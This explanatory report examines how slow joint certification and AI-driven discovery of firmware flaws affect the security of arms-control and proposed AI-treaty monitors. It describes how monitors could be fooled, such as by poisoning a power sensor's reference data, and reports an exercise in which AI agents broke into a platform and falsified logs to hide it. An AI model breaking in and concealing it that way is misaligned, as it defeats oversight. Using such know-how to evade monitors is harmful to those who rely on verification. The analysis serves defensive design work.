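# Keeping treaty monitoring devices secure when certification takes years and AI finds exploits quickly

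## What treaty monitors do and why the time they take to approve matters

A treaty monitor is an instrument that a state allows on its own territory so that another state or an international agency can check that it is keeping its treaty commitments. One example is the camera above the spent-fuel pool of a nuclear power station. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a state could extract for weapons, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) want to know that none of it leaves the pool unannounced. They cannot stay all year, so they leave a camera in a sealed housing. It photographs the pool at short intervals and attaches to each picture a digital signature, a code that nobody can compute without the secret key stored inside the camera. If the inspectors return to find the seal intact and an unbroken run of correctly signed pictures, they have what they call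 continuity of knowledge and do not need to measure the fuel again.

All of that depends on a small computer in a building that belongs to the party under suspicion, called the host. The host and the inspecting party, which relies on the data, need quite different things from that computer.

Certification is the host's check that a foreign device is safe to admit to a sensitive place and will not leak the host's secrets. For a camera, the host checks that the view takes in the pool and not the control room, and that the housing holds no hidden transmitter. Authentication is the inspecting party's check that the device is genuine and its data true. The camera on the wall could be a copy made by the host's engineers, or the real camera with last month's pictures fed into it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012),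 a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that either check is fairly easy alone. Passing both with one device is harder because each party wants to be the last to examine it in private. A host that has been alone with the device could have changed what it reports, and an inspecting party that has been alone with it could have given it a way to leak secrets.

A spent-fuel pool holds few secrets, and in most IAEA inspections the agency designs, builds and authenticates the equipment before the host certifies it. Warheads are harder to monitor because an instrument that confirms the presence of a warhead has to measure radiation that could also reveal the weapon's design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, made of layers of hardware, software and procedure that let out only an agreed answer, such as a light that means "more plutonium than the agreed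 threshold". MacArthur and colleagues point out that a barrier hiding the warhead from the inspectors also hides the evidence they would need to tell whether the light is correct. Monitors for AI would have the same problem, since an AI company's models, code and customer data are worth stealing.

Both checks end in a judgement about electronics, so this section needs some terms from computer security. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. In the camera, it sets the interval between pictures and signs each one. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to control a device or get at its secrets. If the camera's firmware mishandled a certain kind of settings file, an exploit would be a file that let its author replace the stored pictures. A side channel is information that a device leaks through its physical behaviour, such as timing, power use or radio emission.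 The camera's power draw might vary as it signs a picture, and somebody who recorded the variation might work out the signing key. Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip to cause an error that helps the attacker. For example, a brief dip in the supply voltage might make the camera accept firmware that it should have refused.

Side-channel attacks and fault injection usually require an attacker to be close to the device. That requirement protects a server in a guarded building, but it protects a treaty monitor much less, because the monitor sits on the host's premises day and night.

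### The monitors proposed for an AI treaty

An agreement on AI might forbid training runs above a certain size, or require tests before a developer deploys a new model widely. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating, so most proposals put instruments inside. Papers on the subject usually call the party hosting the instruments the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out three technical approaches: network taps, analog sensors and security features inside the AI chips themselves. It also lists whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage, which need no devices.

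A network tap copies or records the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design. A device on every link between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and can't feasibly be used to reconstruct them. The inspecting party would receive only the hashes, while the host would keep the full records. Later, the inspecting party would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computation could check them against the host's declarations.

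This takes little work if the records are sampled. If the host has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, then *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one, regardless of the volume of traffic.

The design also addresses both sets of worries in one device. The host might hide messages in the timing of data packets or in spare fields of their headers, so the tap re-times the packets and overwrites those fields. The inspecting party's hardware might leak the host's data along with the hashes, so a passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host its own copy of everything that leaves. A tap in this position makes it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the wires, but it does not prevent the computation itself. The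 tap is still a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but that would be far from a device that two rival governments have approved.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, from which an inspecting party could infer what kind of work a chip is doing. In a laboratory test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centres, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of permitted work then checked for departures from that work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden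 among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

Those results are good, but they come from a single chip running a small model, and the operator could not touch the probe and did not tune his evasions to the detector. Kimpson's test of the reference recording, which the inspecting party has to make on the operator's own hardware, is more instructive. Kimpson mixed windows of training into the part of the recording that sets the alarm threshold. Adding 18 of them to 340 honest ones cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, with no break-in and no fault in the sensor. The monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work and flagged openly run training almost every time, so testing it on either would not have revealed the problem to the inspecting party.

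Tamper-evident enclosures protect a server or a tap in the same way that the sealed housing protects the camera. They show whether anyone has opened, moved or drilled into the box, but they reveal nothing about the computing inside. Baker and colleagues go further and ask for tamper-proof enclosures, which they list among the things that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

Security features inside AI chips could in principle give monitors the most complete information, because the chip itself would record what it ran. Some of these features are already common in commercial products. Secure boot lets a chip start only software that carries an approved signature, and confidential computing shields data from the machine's own operator. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering signals from several distant servers, whose operators time the replies. The weak point is the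 secret key that the chip uses to identify itself. The *Summary* of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international agreement to restrain AI development, acknowledges that current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting that key and using it to fake the location.

None of these devices is in use under an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances much further.

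Diplomacy is no further along. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither includes any means of verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to a Reuters account cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, and neither government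 has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss several approaches for the two countries and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

So the designers of AI monitors still have time to choose what they build, and their choice should depend on who they expect to attack it.

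### The attacker and what it wants

MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties to a nuclear agreement want it to succeed. That is reasonable for starting a joint engineering project, but too generous for judging whether the finished device is secure. Naci Cankaya, lead author of the network-tap design, assumes more hostile parties in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI. The draft treats the host and inspecting party as rival states with the world's most advanced offensive cyber capabilities, each acting together with all of its domestic companies.

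A host of this kind owns the building and knows the device's design thoroughly, since it took part in approving it. It can also practise its attacks. Cankaya warns that an attacker could rehearse in secret on replicas of the monitoring system and use against the real one only what had worked reliably. Openness, the usual remedy for distrust, makes this easier. MacArthur and colleagues want documentation detailed enough for an independent party to replicate the system, and under joint development each side receives an identical "gold copy". Neither side would accept the device without such openness, but it also gives each side a system on which to test attacks.

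The host also has frontier AI, quite possibly the same systems the treaty covers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and then tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A cheating host would have to do roughly the same, breaking into a monitoring device and then forging its records. But a public website is a much easier target than a minimal, sealed device, and the episode doesn't show how long a good network tap would resist attack.

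The host aims to falsify the data, which defeats authentication. If it switched the monitor off, the inspecting party would notice that the data had stopped, so it has to keep sending plausible signed pictures or hashes for as long as it cheats. In Cankaya's design, the forged hashes must also survive later challenges. The host would rather not try to cheat than be caught even once, which makes it what cryptographers call a covert adversary.

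A hostile inspecting party wants to steal the host's models, code or training data, which would defeat certification. The hard part is getting them out of a guarded building, since controlling a tap is of little use without a path to the outside. But the theft needs to succeed only once, because the host cannot take back a stolen model. An inspecting party that discovers forged data can discard it and inspect again. This difference helps explain why, according to MacArthur and colleagues, the host demands total confidence from certification while the inspecting party settles for "appropriate" confidence from authentication.

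Cankaya proposes to reduce both dangers by shrinking the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In a network tap, that might be little more than the circuit that computes hashes. A small base leaves fewer places for a mistake but doesn't guarantee that there is none. An honest mistake is enough for an attacker, even if the makers built the equipment exactly to the agreed drawings. Implants, which somebody hides in a device before delivery, are a separate problem. Cankaya finds it somewhat reassuring that an attacker would need an exploit that open testing had missed, but how reassuring this is depends on when the testing took place.

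Two governments must examine a treaty monitor before they install it. The approval cycle runs from the design freeze, after which any change requires another examination, to the first day of service. This takes years, so the date of the freeze matters. Cankaya wants AI monitors in place within weeks or months, which would be a sharp break with arms-control practice.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the parties freeze a design in 2027, install it in 2031 and plan to keep it until 2041. The reviewers searched the firmware with the tools of 2027, but the host can search the same firmware with the tools of 2031 and then with those of 2035. Any flaw the host finds was there from the beginning but has become easier to find. If the host finds one in 2033, the hashes keep arriving, correctly signed, with no sign that anything has changed. If the inspecting party learns of the flaw in 2036,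 it still does not know when the host found it, so it has to doubt the earlier records too, and a corrected device has to be examined again. Anyone who approves or relies on such a monitor therefore needs to know for how much of its service life it can be trusted, which the approval certificate does not show.

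## How a device is designed, approved and installed, and where the years go

The IAEA has put instruments into other people's nuclear plants for decades, and its way of approving them is probably the best guide to what happens before a monitor's first day of service. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, divide the life of such an instrument into nine stages. They wrote in 2017 at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on monitoring equipment. ("Safeguards" is the IAEA's name for the measures by which it checks what states declare about their nuclear material.)

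### The nine stages of IAEA equipment

Design starts with requirements, a list of what the device must do. Specialists in the measurement usually write this list, and they may know little about computer security. Haddal and colleagues therefore want security experts to help these specialists work out which features the device must not have. For instance, the device should not contain a radio that the maker has merely switched off in software, because anyone who gains control of the software can switch it on again.

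Designers usually adapt an earlier system and build in parts of commercial products, which is cheaper but means that the device contains code and circuits that nobody on the project created. Manufacturers similarly pick components that are convenient or cheap unless the contract demands otherwise, and their programmers concentrate on making the firmware work. Haddal and colleagues list precautions for design and manufacture, including audits, vetted subcontractors and development networks cut off from the internet. These make it harder for an intruder to alter a drawing, but they would not help anybody notice an accidental mistake in the original.

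Before a system goes into the field, the IAEA tests it at its headquarters. An unattended system typically runs for 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits, and passes if it gets through the whole period without a failure. (Haddal and colleagues put this test before the security review in their diagram and after authorization in their text. The later place seems likelier, since the test serves to weed out badly made or badly configured units.)

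A 90-day run is a modest test even of reliability. If a unit fails at random, with an average of *M* days between failures, it survives 90 days with probability e^(−90/*M*), which is about 5% for *M* = 30. One run without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a device that would fail more than about once a month. The run is almost no test of resistance to attack, because nobody attacks the device during it. If a camera's firmware mishandles a certain settings file, 90 days of normal operation won't expose the flaw.

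In the vulnerability review, an independent team looks for mistakes of that kind and other weaknesses as the design matures. Member states develop equipment for the IAEA through national support programmes, and the reviewers must work under a different programme from the developers. They examine the device as it is at the time, so a later change calls for another review. Prototypes also go through trials in working facilities, where the IAEA learns whether inspectors can use them and what the operators object to.

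Authorization is the IAEA's decision to accept the device. Officials confirm that it meets the users' requirements, that somebody has assessed its security and expected reliability, that the manuals exist and that the agency knows what training its staff will need. General purchasing starts only after that. Authorization often takes several years. As a result, Haddal and colleagues write, development does not keep pace with industry, and today's equipment may lack the protection it will need in five to ten years.

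They advise the recipient to compute a hash of the delivered software and compare it with one obtained through a separate channel, such as a telephone call. A match shows that the software was not changed in transit, but any mistakes it had when it was sent will still be there.

Haddal and colleagues consider use a potentially high-risk stage because safeguards equipment sits on the host's premises. They recommend, among other things, that the agency disable unneeded ports, combine different kinds of instrument and avoid sending units back to the vendor.

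A unit discarded at retirement can show an adversary how the seals work, how the agency configures the system and whether past attacks succeeded. If identical units are still in service, the adversary can also practise attacks on it. Haddal and colleagues want the agency to keep custody of old units until it destroys them, though they concede they knew little about how the agency disposes of equipment or how suppliers make and ship it.

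An independent team looks for the makers' mistakes at one stage, which comes before the several years of authorization. Unless the IAEA orders another review, the team's findings are already some years old when the first unit goes into service.

### How long real devices have taken

The surveillance camera has the clearest dates. ISPO (2006), the office that manages American support for IAEA safeguards, reported that the IAEA launched its Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) in March 2005 with two contracts. The contractors delivered the conceptual design in April 2006 and expected to finish the detailed design that December. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reported that the camera had reached field installation by October 2014.

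Two projects tried to develop equipment that both sides could approve. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to place surplus weapons plutonium under IAEA monitoring (Mayhew, *Verification Is Possible*). The United Kingdom and Norway later studied how a state without nuclear weapons could check that another state had dismantled its warheads. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) gives the early dates of that work, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives its end date.

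| Case | Dates | How far it got | Main causes of delay | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA surveillance camera (NGSS) | March 2005: contracts. April 2006: conceptual design complete. October 2014: field installation under way. 2018–2019: planned end of replacement | In service | Technical and administrative | ISPO; Hadfi |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996: start. 2002: governments end it. 2009: prototype demonstrated. 2010: further tests | Working prototype that the IAEA had still to authenticate | Technical and legal disputes until 2002, then loss of political support | Mayhew |
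| UK–Norway Initiative | 1998: British study announced. 2000: research programme. 2005: offer to a partner. 2007: Norway joins. 2015: end | Research and inspection exercises | Finding a partner; no treaty to supply | Cliff and colleagues; Mayhew and colleagues |

Hadfi's report came 115 months after the camera contracts. The contractors had planned to spend 21 of those months on conceptual and detailed design. If they kept to that plan, more than four fifths of the time went on prototypes, testing, review, authorization and purchasing, for which the IAEA required independent assessments of its suppliers. Installers also had to make the new cameras work with outdated infrastructure in old plants. Politics can explain little of this, because the agency was only replacing the more than 1,200 surveillance cameras it already had in facilities around the world. It expected the replacement to take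 another four to five years, so a camera conceived in 2006 would have reached some plants as late as 2019.

On Hadfi's schedule, the IAEA was still installing these cameras when part of their cryptography became outdated. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) lists six combinations of methods that the camera could use to protect its network connections. Three of them relied on SHA-1, a method of computing hashes. By 2017 researchers had produced a collision, meaning two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Haddal and colleagues were advising against using SHA-1. This did not immediately expose the camera to attack, because it used SHA-1 with a secret key, which a collision alone does not defeat, and it also supported a stronger method.

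Engineering took up only part of the thirteen years between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the demonstration of its prototype. The experts had to build an instrument with an information barrier that would reveal only whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. Their joint working group normally met five times a year. By 2002 it had a workable method on paper, but it had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, what the scheme would cost or when the removal of plutonium from weapons use would count as irreversible. The American and Russian governments then declared the study complete and never resumed the three-way talks. Scientists from the two countries continued without the IAEA and demonstrated the prototype in 2009, and the tests satisfied Russian security officials.

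Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled their disputes with more time, and concludes that laboratories should keep working together whatever the political climate, so that a method is ready when governments want it. This is sensible, but a finished prototype has to be updated as threats change. Mayhew notes that the Trilateral work came before governments treated cybersecurity as a major threat. A modern version would probably need complete isolation from the internet and protection against malware that falsifies readings, as Stuxnet did at an Iranian enrichment plant.

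The British dates show a plainer political delay. The government offered in 2005 to work with a state that had no nuclear weapons, and Norway joined in 2007. Diplomacy seems to have taken up those two years, though British scientists could continue their own research in the meantime.

### Why joint approval is slower

The IAEA was in charge of the camera's design and of its own authorization, but in an agreement between rivals over warheads or AI, either side can veto a monitoring device.

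The Trilateral parties considered what would happen if the IAEA supplied the equipment. According to Mayhew, the host would examine the instrument by undisclosed methods. If the host was satisfied, the IAEA would then have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the instrument during the examination. If the host was not satisfied, it might give no reason and might even keep the instrument. A developer who is given no reason for a refusal has to guess what to change, and each wrong guess adds another round of examination. The parties agreed that they would have to design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they did so. MacArthur and colleagues consider the later work on the prototype only a partial demonstration of joint development.

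Several groups in the host state take part in certification. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper from Sandia, lists the people responsible for facility safety, physical security and information security. A change that suits one group may trouble another. For example, a window in the cabinet that lets inspectors see the circuit boards might let out a radio signal.

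Testing is awkward too. The natural way to test a measuring instrument is to have it measure something whose properties its designer does not know. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the test object for a warhead instrument would be several kilograms of weapons material inside the host's facility, and it is hard to see how inspectors could choose one without the host knowing which. A network tap is easier to test because test traffic costs almost nothing and need not contain any secrets, so the two parties could run as much of it through the tap as they liked.

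That advantage must be weighed against the difficulty of examining programmable electronics. Inspectors can photograph or X-ray a simple circuit and compare it with a drawing, but they can't see what firmware does. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, write that joint approval remains a challenge after 30 years of research and is even harder when the equipment contains programmable devices. They propose dividing the equipment into modules so that one party can supply a module it cares about in a way the other can trust.

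### Two ways to save time

Each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private, and MacArthur and colleagues devised a procedure to deal with this. The parties develop the system together. The host certifies several copies, and the inspecting party picks one at random for use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest are kept under joint seal as spares. The parties then test the chosen copy together and use it. Neither has to hand the working instrument back to the other for another private examination, which could save several rounds of examination.

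This gives a host that wants to cheat undetected very poor odds. Suppose that it has certified ten copies and secretly altered *m* of them, that the inspecting party chooses one at random to use and another to take home, and that dismantling always reveals an alteration. The host succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the one taken home is not, which has probability (*m*/10) × ((10 − *m*)/9). Even if the host makes its best choice and alters five, it succeeds only 28% of the time, and half the time the inspecting party takes home an altered copy and discovers the alteration.

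Under this procedure, both parties must keep watch over the copies from the moment of selection, which MacArthur and colleagues admit could become cumbersome and expensive. A more important limitation, for a monitor that will face years of attack, is that random selection only reveals differences between copies. A flaw in the agreed design is present in all ten, so the inspecting party could take nine home, find that every one matches the drawings, and still install a vulnerable device.

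Brotz proposes saving time by having the parties inspect the design as it develops. They begin with a complete list of permitted functions, and anything not on the list is forbidden. They then check each product of the development process against the last one they accepted. For a circuit board, they would compare the circuit diagram with the requirements, the list of connections with the diagram, and the physical layout with the list of connections. This lets them find disagreements while they are still easy to resolve. One party could instead build the whole device and present it for approval, but Brotz expects that inspection to be harder and its result less certain.

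This scheme uses two kinds of comparison. In an exact comparison, the inspectors check a device's firmware, bit by bit or by its hash, against a copy they have already accepted. This leaves very little doubt and makes later checks easy. Accepting that copy in the first place requires a functional comparison, which is a judgement that two different descriptions, such as source code and the machine code made from it, do the same things and nothing more. Brotz acknowledges that a functional match is likely to leave some doubt, and that many of the tools for establishing one are still research projects or do not exist.

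Cankaya wants to build network taps for AI monitoring from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. These taps would run no software, which would remove a large source of mistakes, but an FPGA needs functional comparisons of its own. Inspectors have to compare the code that describes the circuit with the requirements, the resulting list of connections with that code, and the file that configures the chip with the list of connections.

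### What a pass cannot prove

Brotz lists eight types of functional comparison, and a device containing a processor, an FPGA and a custom circuit board might need all of them. Even if each comparison looks convincing, small doubts add up. For illustration, if inspectors had an independent 2% chance of overlooking something in each comparison, the chance that they overlooked something in at least one of the eight would be 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%.

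Brotz proposes two measures of how good the comparisons are. Sensitivity is the share of matching designs that a method accepts, and specificity is the share of deliberately modified designs that it rejects. Testers could estimate both, but the specificity they find depends on the modifications they think of. If they added a hidden function to a hundred designs and caught all hundred, they would learn little about an honest mistake in the original design.

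In the earlier example of the camera that mishandles a settings file, the machine code matches the source code because the compiler translated the mistake accurately. The loaded firmware also matches the accepted copy. Only comparing the source code with the requirements could reveal the problem, and only if the requirements specified what the camera should do with a malformed file. Testers can't try every file either, because even a 64-byte file has 2^512 possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

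Formal verification can give stronger assurance than testing, because engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. This is practical for small programs, which is another reason to keep the trusted computing base small. The proof still depends on the specification being right, though, and an ordinary proof about a program does not cover side channels or fault injection. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a device can therefore pass every inspection and still contain a flaw that the inspectors did not find with the tools and time they had.

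### Estimates for AI monitors

No government has taken an AI monitor through any of these stages, so the available figures are forecasts or targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed set.

| What somebody has to build | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances with ordinary fences and cameras | Under 2 years |
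| Sensors for chip activity, such as power draw or network traffic | 1–3 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof chips | 1–5 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2–5 years |
| Data centre that both parties trust to re-run samples of work | 1–6 years |

These are times to design and implement each measure, and technical research takes up most of them. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers. They also assume that, with such political will, a rival state would approve a device almost immediately, and nuclear experience makes this assumption the hardest to accept. Urgency can speed up contracts and signatures,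 but it does much less to speed up an engineer's decision about whether a rival's device is safe. The United States did not have to trust equipment from the country it feared when it responded to the 2001 attacks.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a trusted data centre might take years of collaboration, because any of the many companies that supply its chips could come under suspicion. Harack and colleagues' scheme also includes a data centre verified by both parties, along with narrow-purpose hardware.

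The estimate for fences and cameras could be right even though the IAEA needed more than nine years for its new camera. Scher and Thiergart have existing cameras in mind, whereas the IAEA was developing a new one with its own encryption, signing and tamper protection. Much of the difference between two years and ten may depend on whether the parties accept existing equipment, along with any flaws it already has.

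Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement for the system, not a forecast. He would save time by retrofitting existing data centres and using established technology and supply chains, and he says engineers could build the system "in principle" from off-the-shelf parts. Those choices shorten design and manufacture but not necessarily approval. Under Brotz's definition, equipment comes from whichever party last had sole control of it, so if the host buys a standard network card in a shop, the inspecting party has to examine it as host-supplied equipment.

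His more radical idea is to do without joint approval of the chips. Each party would rely only on digital hardware it had made and assembled at home, and would still distrust the rival's hardware even after inspecting it. The parties would compare results from their separate devices and jointly inspect only analog components, such as the passive splitter on the fibre. If this works, it removes the part of joint approval that researchers have not solved in 30 years of work.

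The remaining steps would still take time. The host has to let its rival's hardware into the building and make sure that the splitter and the other barriers stop every leak. The parties also have to test the system for false alarms and agree on what happens when a hash fails to match, since the cause could be cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray. Cankaya raises this last problem and asks readers for solutions. A single 90-day test would use up three months of his timeline. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about the proposal, emphasises at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

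Some parts of a monitoring system are much closer to ready than others. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya judges taps between a data centre and the outside world to be the most viable, at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Taps on the far heavier traffic inside it would probably need to be introduced gradually. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with enough access can often stand in for technology that is not ready. Two governments in a hurry could therefore begin with inspectors, guards and existing cameras, and put taps on the outside links once each government had examined them. This would leave time to examine the taps properly, but it would also let more of the rival's people into the buildings where the secrets are.

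## Judging how fast AI finds flaws in firmware

Flaws in existing equipment matter more when the host can find them easily. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI on a treaty monitor, so an estimate has to start from tests on the closest equivalents: the network software in industrial devices, complete firmware from routers and controllers, the code that starts a server, and the Linux kernel. Most of these results come from companies that sell AI models or security services, and all the results need some adjustment before they can be applied to a sealed camera or a network tap.

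### Network software in industrial devices

A device on a network needs a TCP/IP stack, the software that divides outgoing data into packets and reassembles incoming ones. Makers of industrial and medical equipment often use a stack someone else wrote, so one flaw can affect many products. Forescout, a security company, searched ten stacks with publicly available Claude models and reported in November 2026 that it had confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new.

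Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how the search worked. Ordinary scanning programs marked suspicious patterns in the code, following 32 rules that the researchers had drawn up using records from earlier investigations. AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach each suspicious passage and exploit it. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the fault, and the researchers could guide it. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80.

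Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual analysis in Project Memoria, its study of 14 stacks in 2020 and 2021. The comparison favors the AI because Project Memoria had already covered seven of the ten stacks, and the 90 hours exclude writing the rules, preparing the software to run and refining the agents' instructions. Forescout had also concluded from Project Memoria that bugs in these stacks are "almost predictable" because the same mistakes keep recurring, so its researchers knew what to look for. But a treaty host would have the same advantages, since it would spend years helping to approve the device and could prepare its tools in that time. The 90 hours are therefore a fair guide to how quickly it could repeat a search whenever a better model came out.

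Inspecting the code cost $935 in model fees, and the whole search cost between $1,200 and $2,300. Infosecurity Magazine reports Forescout's figure of $2.58 per finding, which is $935 divided by all 362 initial findings, most of which were duplicates or invalid. The higher total of $2,300 works out to about $35 per new flaw. Forescout acknowledges that the work still needed experts, and 80 hours of an expert's time would cost more than all the model fees.

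The system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws. It was best at finding memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. It was worse at finding logic or design mistakes, such as using a predictable number where a random one is needed. For some targets, the researchers had only compiled code, the form a processor runs, so the tools had to reconstruct a readable version. Inspecting these targets cost about six times as much and took twice as long.

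A rediscovery rate of 40% limits a reviewer far more than an attacker. Suppose that a device contains five exploitable flaws and that a search finds each one independently with probability 0.4. An attacker needs only one flaw and finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. A reviewer who wants the approved device to have no exploitable flaws must find all five, which has a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1%.

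AI can find flaws that an earlier manual review missed. In April 2026 Forescout used AI to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of them was in code that Forescout's team had already analysed by hand. All 50 models Forescout tested in that study completed its vulnerability research tasks. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed basic tasks of that kind.

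### Complete firmware images

A network stack is only one part of a device's firmware. In November 2026, Finite State, which sells firmware analysis to manufacturers, announced the results of six months' work on 35 complete firmware images from routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and small devices without a conventional operating system. Its AI pipeline produced 802 candidates for one class of flaw, in which an attacker can make the device run their own commands or code. These candidates had passed a first screening, but the researchers could demonstrate only 68 of them on the code the manufacturers had shipped. Including memory errors, the researchers demonstrated more than 140 exploits.

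Some of the other 734 candidates may have been real flaws that went undemonstrated because the firmware would not run properly. Researchers without the device usually test firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware, and Finite State lists emulation and poorly supported hardware among its practical obstacles. A treaty host would avoid this difficulty because joint development would give it an identical copy of the monitor, on which it could test every candidate.

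However, the announcement does not give the number of images with no demonstrated flaw. That number would be more useful than the total to someone approving a monitor, since a few badly written routers could account for many of the 68. A flaw of this class requires a program that passes outside text to a command interpreter, as a router's settings page might. A camera with neither a settings page nor a command interpreter has no flaws of this kind.

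### Code that many people had already read

Engineers sometimes prefer old, public code because others have had years to find its mistakes, but a flaw in EDK II is a warning against relying on that scrutiny. EDK II is the open-source code from which most manufacturers build UEFI firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) reports that practically every independent supplier of UEFI firmware uses EDK II extensively, as does Microsoft's hardened version.

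Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently, Google with its Gemini models and Anthropic with an unreleased research model. ilSoftware.it dates the flaw to April 2008, while TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* makes it slightly younger, at 16 years old. In a laboratory, Google used it to start an unsigned operating system that Secure Boot, which checks that software is approved, should have blocked. An attacker needs some control over the local network and must act while the server is starting up over it. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, although a fix published ahead of schedule had revealed the details while many servers still lacked it.

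Servers in a data centre monitored under an AI treaty are likely to contain the flawed code, and some proposals rely on secure boot and similar features to verify what a machine is running. A monitor built on an ordinary server board would probably contain the code too. TecnoAndroid reports that an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each model, firmware version and configuration. That is a real obstacle for a criminal attacking thousands of different servers, but it would hardly slow down a treaty host, because all the monitors would be identical and the approval documents would state the exact version.

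The flaw's age makes the discovery look more impressive than it was. Many people had read the affected package's code, but perhaps few of them closely. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since 2023, according to ilSoftware.it. Quarkslab, a French security company, had earlier found nine other flaws in it during what it called a "cursory inspection", SecurityWeek reports. Several projects then tested the code with large numbers of malformed inputs and missed this flaw.

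OpenBSD is a better test of careful review, since its developers have made security their main aim for decades. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in it. A monitor's designers can expect careful programmers to leave fewer mistakes, but evidently some will remain.

Old code can be a risk even in a device without a network connection. runZero, another security company, used AI-assisted testing to find seven flaws in FatFs, a small library that lets cameras, drones and industrial controllers read memory cards. An attacker could reach the flaws through a malformed USB drive, memory card or firmware update file, according to SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library*. A treaty camera that delivers its pictures on a memory card also needs code to read the card, so a host who can handle the card between visits could use it to attack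 the camera.

### The Linux kernel

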